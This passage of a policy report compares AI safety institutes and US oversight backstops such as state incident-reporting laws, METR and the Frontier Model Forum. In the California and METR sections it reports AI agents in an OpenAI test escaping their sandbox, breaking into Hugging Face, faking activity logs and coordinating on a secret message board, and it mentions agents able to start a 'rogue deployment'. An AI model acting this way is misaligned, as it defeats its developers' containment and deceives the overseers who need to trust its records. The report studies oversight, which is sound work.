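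In April 2025, Euronews (2025) reported that the standards would not be ready until 2026. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced emergency measures to finish them by the last quarter of 2026, which would still miss the original legal deadline. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready.

The AI Act could have taken effect without the standards, because a company may show in other ways that its system meets the law's requirements. But if the company follows a standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the system complies with the matching part of the law. Without the standards, each company would have had to work out more of the technical detail itself and persuade regulators that its answer was good enough.

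In *What happened*, adamleonsmith attributes the committee's slow progress to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for agreement in a very large committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. More money might have helped with some of these problems, but it could not have made companies, unions and regulators agree on what the law requires.

Borrowing an international standard did not solve the problem either. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, in 2023, but the Commission found it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management rules because the two define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk generally means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while in the Act it concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. A well-made standard that is already available can therefore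 still be unsuitable as a backstop for a particular law.

The emergency measures relied on a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider committee would see each draft before it went to public enquiry, when national bodies vote and anyone can comment. If the draft passed, CEN and CENELEC would skip the usual second vote and hold technical comments for the next edition. This saves time, but it could leave a known mistake in a published standard until that edition appears.

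The Commission must still review each standard after it is published. Its review of the drafts in February 2025 found problems with their scope, level of detail and how well they fitted together. If a finished standard fails, the Commission can reconsider writing its own "common specifications", which would give companies the same legal presumption. In February 2026 it had no plans to write them and was considering guidance instead, which is quicker to issue but gives companies less legal certainty.

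### Who can afford to take part

The main objection to relying on private committees is that companies pay many of the experts who write the rules for those companies' products. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the EU's ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standards. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and disclose who employs its experts, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

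The Commission replied that standards need technical experts and that companies are the main users. It also cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The survey casts doubt on claims of a corporate majority, but an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the Commission had no official figures to check the survey against. The committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

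The number of experts is also a poor measure of their influence. According to a presentation on the European Trade Union Confederation's experience, given at a January event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. The confederation may comment on drafts, but only the 34 national bodies can vote, and it doesn't have an expert for each one. A large technology company can pay someone to follow the drafts for years and attend meetings in several countries. Asking a small group of experts who are already active to finish late drafts may give even more influence to people whose employers can spare them.

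On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission. The ombudsman accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and suggested ways for it to push the committees to be more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

That review is probably the best answer to the objection, and it depends on public employees. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials and scientists examined the drafts using a checklist with criteria such as reproducible tests and clear requirements. Private committees can take over much of the drafting when an agency closes, but the public still needs someone outside industry to judge the result. The United States has no equivalent approval step for voluntary AI standards, so NIST's comments during drafting matter more there.

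Publishing the committee's minutes and the names of the experts' employers would cost little and would let outsiders check claims of corporate control. The Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's main law on standards. The proposal includes new rules on transparency and participation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The European Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on it.

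## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and other governments compare

UK AISI has no more legal protection than the US centre, and either government could close its institute without asking the legislature. But the British institute has grown and kept publishing under three prime ministers, while the American one has lost its directors and much of its freedom to publish. The EU AI Office has strong legal powers but fewer staff than UK AISI.

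| Body | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Head | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministers' decision | Multi-year plans, annual votes | About 200 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | None |
| EU AI Office | EU regulation and a Commission decision | Seven-year plan, annual budgets | More than 125 in 2025 | Lucilla Sioli at launch | Demand information, test or restrict models, fine |
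| South Korea's institute | A law lets the science minister run one | Annual budgets | About 30 planned at launch | Kim Myung-joo at launch | None |
| Canada's institute | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | Mostly outside researchers | Two academics direct the research | None |
| Japan's institute | Government decision | Annual budgets | A small secretariat | Akiko Murakami at launch | None |

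### UK AISI under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023, and Labour won power the following July. Within a month Labour shelved £1.3 billion of promised computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, but it kept the institute. The institute's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the Treasury raised the ministry's research budget by 8.5% above inflation that autumn.

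The new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also promised a law that would make the institute an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control. Parliament has not passed such a law, and the AI Security Institute still describes itself as a research organisation within the ministry.

In February 2025 Kyle changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. He added a team to study criminal misuse and said that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. The institute would also work more closely with the national security community, according to the announcement, which ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* reprints. It had already joined GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, in a new AI security laboratory with £8.22 million of initial government money, as Sims reported. Developers don't seem to have minded the change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario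 Amodei, said in the announcement that the company would keep working closely with the institute.

Oliver Ilott left as the institute's director around September 2025, and Adam Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). The institute's work continued under him. DSIT's annual report (2026), published in July, records that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, issued its first report on trends in frontier AI, signed access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. The number of models tested can't be compared directly with the US centre's count of evaluations.

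The institute's structure probably helped. A job advertisement from the AI Security Institute describes the director and the chief research officer as "equal co-leaders", so the institute would still have a leader if one of them left. The institute can also recruit more widely than the US centre, which hires only American citizens. Beaumont (2025) describes experts "drawn from around the world" in *Our 2025 year in review*.

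People who leave the institute also tend to stay in or close to government. Ilott now leads an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's department, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser in September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would stay on as vice-chair and advise the taskforce. By then de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser, was running the institute under a Labour government. In Washington, by contrast, Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job after four days because of a company he had worked for.

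### A budget without shutdowns

British ministries stay open during budget disputes. Parliament normally approves part of their next year's budget in advance, and a government that can't pass its budget is expected to resign or call an election. Spending reviews also set plans for several years at a time. DSIT's research settlement, for example, provides £58.5 billion from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

However, that settlement goes to the department, and no law reserves a share of it for UK AISI. The National Audit Office (2025) found that the department had committed 34% of its allocation up to 2028–29 to contracts it can't cancel. Ministers have much more freedom with the rest. The department also spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, so a large allocation doesn't guarantee that the money will be spent.

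UK AISI put its budget at £66 million a year in 2025, which is consistent with the $80–90 million implied by press comparisons with the US centre. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The Treasury did not specify a period for the money in its list of measures, but spread over three years it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

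The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats and won't regulate anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the lab up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models, so it will depend on two American companies for up to twice as much as the British government is providing.

### Seventeen days without new American models

British ministers could not protect UK AISI from a US government decision. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the United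 States came first "because they're American companies".

A minister told Parliament that UK AISI had worked with Anthropic on the original Mythos model before its release (Westminster Brief). UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

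No law required the companies to agree to the White House's request, but a developer that refused could reasonably expect trouble. In June the administration had used export controls to block Anthropic's models, and by July it was choosing which companies could use new ones, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two press reports, so the gap for Mythos 5.1 was probably longer. They conclude that UK AISI can no longer count on early access, and want it to do more work that doesn't depend on access, such as maintaining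 shared testing tools and helping British testing firms.

A British law compelling access to models would have helped only partly. It could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but a company caught between the two governments could comply with both by delaying the British release. The law would work better against a developer that was merely reluctant to give access.

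### Law, money, ministers or results?

UK AISI has done better than the US centre partly because steady budgets let it hire and plan without the risk of a shutdown. It also has several times as much money. But the US centre's appropriation was steady too, and its worst problems in 2026 came from the White House. Legal status doesn't explain the difference, because neither body is established by statute.

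Links with intelligence agencies give UK AISI expertise and powerful allies in government. But these links didn't secure access to Mythos 5.1, despite the close intelligence relationship between Britain and the United States. They may have helped end the cut-off, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Support from ministers probably matters most, and the institute seems to have earned it by being useful. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and stressed their uncertainty. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute published the letter at Burnham's request (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter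 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The US centre could hardly have done the same in a year when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing.

Burnham has since made the institute more central to British policy. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

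This kind of protection might not survive a hostile prime minister, and UK AISI has not yet worked under one. Labour already agreed with the institute when it inherited it from the Conservatives, which made the change of government a much easier test than the one the US centre faced in January 2025. A hostile British government could cut the institute's budget, replace its directors or stop its reports as easily as the White House could restrict the US centre.

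### The EU AI Office has powers that outlast it

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, and could dissolve it the same way. But the AI Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, and treats every mention of the office as a mention of the Commission. If the office disappeared, the Commission would keep all its powers and duties but would have to find other staff to carry them out.

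Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have limits. The Act covers models that companies offer in the European Union, so it gives the Commission no general right to test a model reserved for American customers. The Commission may also decide not to open a case, so political leaders who wanted to avoid a trade dispute with Washington could leave the powers unused without repealing anything.

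The EU AI Office also has staffing problems. It had more than 125 people in 2025, but only one of its five original units dealt mainly with AI safety. The others worked on regulation, robotics research, innovation and public uses of AI. Weeks before the first duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, the office reportedly still had no lead scientific adviser. It hired many of its specialists on contracts limited to six years, so those hired in 2024 will have to leave or find a permanent post by 2030.

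The Commission has tried to buy some of the missing expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help over three years, with separate contracts for subjects such as chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Congress gives the US centre roughly that much for a single year. The contractors can build and run tests, but Commission officials still have to decide whether a result justifies ordering a company to change its product.

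A budget dispute in Brussels would be less disruptive than one in Washington, because the EU's "provisional twelfths" rule lets the Commission keep spending when the annual budget is late.

### How a legal duty survives a change of date

EU laws usually enter into force on one date and apply on another. The AI Act became law when it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but an article near the end sets different dates for its duties to begin. The EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later by amending those dates and left the main duties in the text.

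The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, but the European Parliament and the member governments had to agree to it. If they had not finished in time, the original duties would have started on schedule, whether or not the standards were ready. This is a useful protection against neglect, because moving a legal deadline in the EU requires a public vote. In the United States, officials can delay the centre's testing simply by not doing it.

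Postponing a duty still has lasting effects. Under the Act's transitional rules, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their makers later change the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring system in early 2027 may therefore escape rules that would have covered it under the original timetable, leaving job applicants whom the system wrongly rejects without the protection of those rules. A second postponement would also be easier to argue for than the first, since companies that delayed their preparations would again be unready.

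The rules for general-purpose models followed a different timetable. They took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, a developer could break the law without risking a fine from the AI Office. Many large developers signed a voluntary code of practice in that period and so gave the office some information, but Meta refused to sign.

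### South Korea, Canada and Japan

South Korea's government launched its institute inside a state-funded electronics research institute on 27 November 2024, six days before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, passed a general AI law on 26 December and impeached the acting president the next day. The law took effect on schedule in January 2026, under a new president from the opposing party.

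That law gives the institute a legal basis that its British and American counterparts lack. But under the law the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, so a minister could choose not to. As in Europe, the legal duties began on time but the penalties were delayed, with the government promising not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Canada's AI safety institute kept operating after a proposed AI law failed. The government launched the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. In January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which killed a bill that would have regulated high-impact AI systems. The institute already had its money and did not need the bill, so it continued under the next prime minister, Mark Carney. Five-year funding worked better than waiting for a statute would have. But the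 institute spends most of its effort on research by outside academics, and C$10 million a year would not pay for testing like UK AISI's.

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within a government technology agency and had worked under three prime ministers by October 2025. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that relies on cooperation and sets no penalties. Governments have had few reasons to fight over the institute because it has too little power over companies to worry them much.

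### If one institute stops

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help. An international network links many of them. The United States chaired its first full meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has no treaty and no power to obtain models, so each member contributes whatever staff and model access it has.

In the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Singapore led a second exercise in ten languages, and a third covered AI agents. These exercises help institutes understand or repeat each other's work. But the first two used models that anyone could download, so they don't show that members can share access to an unreleased model.

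Shared tools are the easiest thing to preserve. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. If UK AISI closed, they could keep running their copies, but they would lose the team that maintains the software and would not have the institute's private test questions.

The network is less fragile because it does not depend on a single host, and its leadership has already moved once. The Trump administration was less supportive of international work on AI safety, and in December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The US centre stayed a member.

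The agreement between Britain and the United States has also lasted. The two governments signed it in April 2024, promising to build common tests, exchange staff and share information about risks. Late that year, their institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Since the signing, both countries have changed governments and both institutes have changed names. The institutes still worked together on the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026, the month the US centre's director resigned.

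### Can a foreign institute see the same model?

UK AISI has partly filled in for the US centre. While the centre's reports were halted, Americans could still get some information about American models from UK AISI's test findings, which Transformer noted were included in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents. But the developers wrote those documents and decided how much to include.

Whether UK AISI can get access depends on why the US centre has stopped. If a funding lapse had closed the centre, or it was short of chemists, a developer could send the model to London and receive confidential advice, as it often does already. The US government might not benefit as much, because its evaluators could be on furlough when the results arrived. British testers also can't run tests that rely on American secrets without permission, and their agreement with the developer may limit what they can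 pass on.

If the White House objects, as it did in September, foreign testing can fail as a backstop when an independent opinion would be most useful. An objection matters much less for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can stop a foreign institute from testing a copy. The EU can threaten penalties if a company offers a model in Europe and refuses to cooperate, but it can't make the US government approve the export of an unreleased model.

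In September, developers were asked to wait for an American review before sharing their models with Britain. This request would have been especially harmful during a shutdown. If it had still applied while American evaluators were on furlough, UK AISI would have been waiting for a review that those evaluators were not allowed to finish.

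## State offices, independent evaluators and industry bodies as backstops

A foreign institute can lose access to American models when the White House objects, as UK AISI did in September 2026. Several bodies inside the United States could take over part of the US centre's work, and none of them closes when Congress misses a funding deadline. California and New York have laws requiring developers to report serious incidents. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests models with the developers' permission. The Frontier Model Forum lets the largest developers exchange information about risks, and the AI Incident Database collects published reports of AI failures.

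None of these bodies could completely replace the centre, because none has all five things it would need: access to unreleased models, people who can test them, legal power over developers, funding that a federal dispute can't stop, and a way to warn the public.

| Backstop | Access to models | Technical skill | Legal power | Money | Public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | None; it receives developers' reports | Limited | Compulsory reports, with penalties | State | Yearly and anonymised, from 2027 |
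| New York's AI office | None; it will receive developers' reports | One full-time hire by September 2026 | Registration, reports, rules and penalties | State | Annual report |
| METR | Whatever developers allow | High | None | Donations and some foreign government money | Public reports, once developers clear confidential details |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members build the models | High | None | Members' fees | Whatever members agree to publish |
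| AI Incident Database | None | Research and editing | None | Donations and grants | Open to everyone |

### What California receives

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

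Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mainly with fires, floods and earthquakes. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

The office also receives information that federal officials can get only with a developer's consent. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summaries matter because developers may use a model internally for weeks before releasing it. But the state can't check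 the assessments because it receives only the summaries, not the models.

Members of the public can use the same online portal to report an incident confidentially. They can't find out what others have reported, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office may share them with the governor and legislators, and companies can redact what they call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). The first anonymised public summary is due in 2027. The number of reports received so far isn't public. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

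The frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare a company's promises with its behaviour. In February the Midas Project, a private watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this. A small nonprofit could do the first check without the state's help, but only California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking SB 53.

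### The hack that fell below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The AI agents found a flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that the test answers might be stored there. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

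OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some dangerous deception by a model, but exempts behaviour that a safety evaluation was designed to bring out.

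That exemption is debatable in this case. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks more like deceiving the developer. Snow spoke about two weeks before OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed accounts. An office with its own technical investigators might have reconsidered the question, though the decision would still have depended on how dangerous the deception was.

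A lower reporting threshold would have covered the hack. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its risk controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. That definition would bring in many more reports, some of them trivial, and the office receiving them would need more staff. For a backstop, too many reports is probably better than too few, since the office can raise a threshold that is too low but can't study incidents it never hears about.

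California may lower its threshold. In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory outside testing, and state power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and a new governor will decide whether to adopt these recommendations. State oversight also depends on political leaders, and the emergency office is part of the governor's administration.

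The attorney general is more independent because Californians elect that official separately from the governor. Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack even though SB 53 did not require a report. If a governor lost interest in AI, the attorney general could still use general powers to investigate companies.

### New York starts in January

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it lets a new office write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

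New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, but developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Large developers must also register with DIGIT and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states define catastrophic risk the same way. This is convenient for companies, but New York's faster deadline may help little with an incident like the Hugging Face hack if it doesn't count as critical there either.

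DIGIT is very new. In September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He had about 100 days to prepare for the law. DIGIT has since opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January. It has no incident reports to publish yet, and its annual reports on the safety of frontier models will come later.

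A lawyer with compliance experience is a sensible first hire for an office that has to write rules and register companies, but the office will need other expertise if it has to judge a technical report within days. New York has more capacity for enforcement. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Her office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development, so the state can learn of incidents that a company has decided not to report.

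The Department of Financial Services covers most of its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. If it funds DIGIT by charging AI developers in the same way, the work could continue through a federal lapse or a late state budget. As with a federal levy, a fixed formula would be safer than negotiating with each company.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Three states asking for similar reports could duplicate a lot of work, but they could back each other up if they shared what they received. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of a financial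 regulator. An emergency office in one state could then learn quickly that another state had received a report about the same model.

### What Washington can take away

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and states that don't comply risk losing federal money for broadband, as Government Technology reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one more expensive to keep. A court or Congress could also block the law altogether, which is known as pre-emption.

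Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. So far the differences are not very large, since New York rewrote its Act partly to match California's. A developer that has prepared a framework for one state can use it in the other.

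Pre-emption looks much riskier for continuity. The Great American AI Act would have moved regulation of model development from the states to the federal government, with the US centre as the main testing office. During a funding lapse, many staff at developers' only regulator might then have been on furlough. Congress could reduce this risk by suspending pre-emption whenever the federal office is closed. Companies would have to keep their state reporting channels ready, which would cost little if the states and the federal government used the same form.

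Under SB 53, California can designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own duty to report critical safety incidents, and developers can then comply with that rule instead. The federal rule "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California", according to the text published by Counsel Stack, so the state might not receive those reports. New York's office may also accept federal rules as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

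Suppose a developer discovers a critical incident on the first day of a 43-day lapse like the one that began on 1 October 2025. Under the states' own rules, the developer must report it to New York by 4 October and to California by 16 October. If both states have accepted a federal substitute, the report may go only to a federal agency and sit unread until 13 November. Neither state has to designate a federal rule, and each could refuse unless it also receives a copy of every report.

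States also depend on the federal government for expertise. Developers have to explain in their SB 53 frameworks how they take account of national standards, and NIST writes much of the relevant American guidance. If NIST stops updating it, the state law stays in force but the standards it refers to go out of date. The states have no equivalent of the US centre's classified tests. California's emergency office can pass an incident report to the federal government, but during a funding lapse there may be no federal staff available to interpret it.

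*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure that serious incidents are reported to the government. The state has begun to recruit people who can help. Michael Chen, who helped write the study, now works at the emergency office, and Rob Reich, one of the experts behind Newsom's November proposals, is a former senior adviser to the US centre. A few good appointments would let the state ask developers much better questions, but building a laboratory to test the answers would take years.

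### What METR can and cannot see

METR already has the technical staff that the states lack. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. None of the funders it names is a US agency, so a US government shutdown would not stop it from paying salaries. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, which rules out many of the wealthiest people who care about its work as donors.

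METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models at no charge. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions couldn't cut METR's budget, but it could withdraw both the free tokens and access to its models.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model it was using internally, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about what the models could do and how staff monitored them (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without people knowing (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)).

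No American government body has published anything comparable. The assessment also covered models the companies were already using internally, which a pre-release test would reach too late. METR wrote the public report, but each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could include, so readers have METR's judgement without all of the evidence for it. Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with the US centre but did not take part. METR has since listed a second exercise, from August to October, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

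The investigation of the Hugging Face hack was more restricted. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They examined a secret message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

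OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

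The public learned a lot about how the agents behaved but much less about whether the company could have stopped them sooner. It would have learned even less without OpenAI's cooperation, so the researchers were probably right to accept the terms. A public investigator should not have to accept such terms. Bonta's office can demand documents about what happened in May, and it would benefit from hiring people like the METR researchers to read them.

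In early 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a London group that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, access to Claude Opus 4.6 in the last two weeks before release. Apollo found no severe misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. According to Anthropic's safety documents, Apollo thought it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. An evaluator with good access can still need more time than the release schedule allows, and a government laboratory would have had the same problem.

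Few organisations can still do this work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, is trying to increase that number. It develops standards for auditing AI companies but does not carry out audits, so it could help new evaluators start but could not replace METR or Apollo if they had to close.

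### Auditors with a federal licence

The Great American AI Act would have made independent checks compulsory. The US centre would have licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers obeyed the law and whether their safety measures were good enough.

Under the draft's standard, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each is. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, so a developer that could choose its auditor would have an incentive to look for the more optimistic one.

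The centre's fees would have paid for the licensing office, but auditors also need a source of income. In financial auditing, the audited company pays the auditor. The same arrangement in AI would leave auditors dependent on a few very large clients.

Audits would continue at first if the licensing office closed. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for continuing work remains valid while a timely renewal request is pending. Existing auditors could keep working, and the fees might keep some federal staff at work too, but new auditors could not enter the market. If all the licensing staff were away, nobody would investigate a complaint about a bad audit or read an alarming report when it arrived. The draft could have dealt with this by requiring auditors to send urgent findings to a second agency.

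California has passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up both. State-approved auditors could keep working if a federal licensing office closed, but federal pre-emption might remove that option. Congress should at least let California-approved auditors act while the federal office is shut.

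### How Scale and the US centre shared a test

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and the US centre, is an example of government and a private organisation sharing a function. FedScoop reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of security risks, while Scale had the expertise and capacity to build the test. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them.

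The two sides worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not give its partner money. This is useful in a funding lapse because Scale's side of the work doesn't depend on an appropriation. Its engineers could keep running the 600 questions on new models while their federal partners were on furlough, provided the work didn't require government systems or supervision.

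Someone with authority still has to act on the results. Scale's Max Fenkell said the government has to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions. A high score alone doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since the same chemistry has harmless uses. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. During a lapse, Scale could report that a new model shared this weakness, but would have no official to tell it whether the weakness was serious enough to delay a release.

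Scale also has a conflict of interest, because Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. That doesn't discredit the benchmark, and the government's involvement in writing it offers some protection. But if Scale ran the test alone during a shutdown, a rival of Meta could reasonably ask for another organisation to check the scores. The centre could give a second partner the questions in advance, though each extra copy makes a leak more likely.

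### A private channel and a public list

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members fund it, and in 2025 it announced an agreement for them to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. A developer that finds a new way round its safeguards can warn its competitors through this channel, and those that have the same weakness can fix it the same day.

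During a federal closure, the Forum may be the fastest way to spread such a warning among the biggest companies. But the warning would not reach developers outside the group, and members have no duty to tell the public. Members also have to consider competition law, and the 2015 act's protection for sharing information about cyberattacks could end with the next funding lapse, when they would most need the Forum.

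The AI Incident Database is open to anyone, but its editors depend mainly on news coverage and other published reports. Between May and July 2026 it added 148 incidents, numbered 1471 to 1618 (AI Incident Database, 2026). They range from fraud to disputes over rents and layoffs, so most have little to do with the catastrophic risks that the US centre studies.

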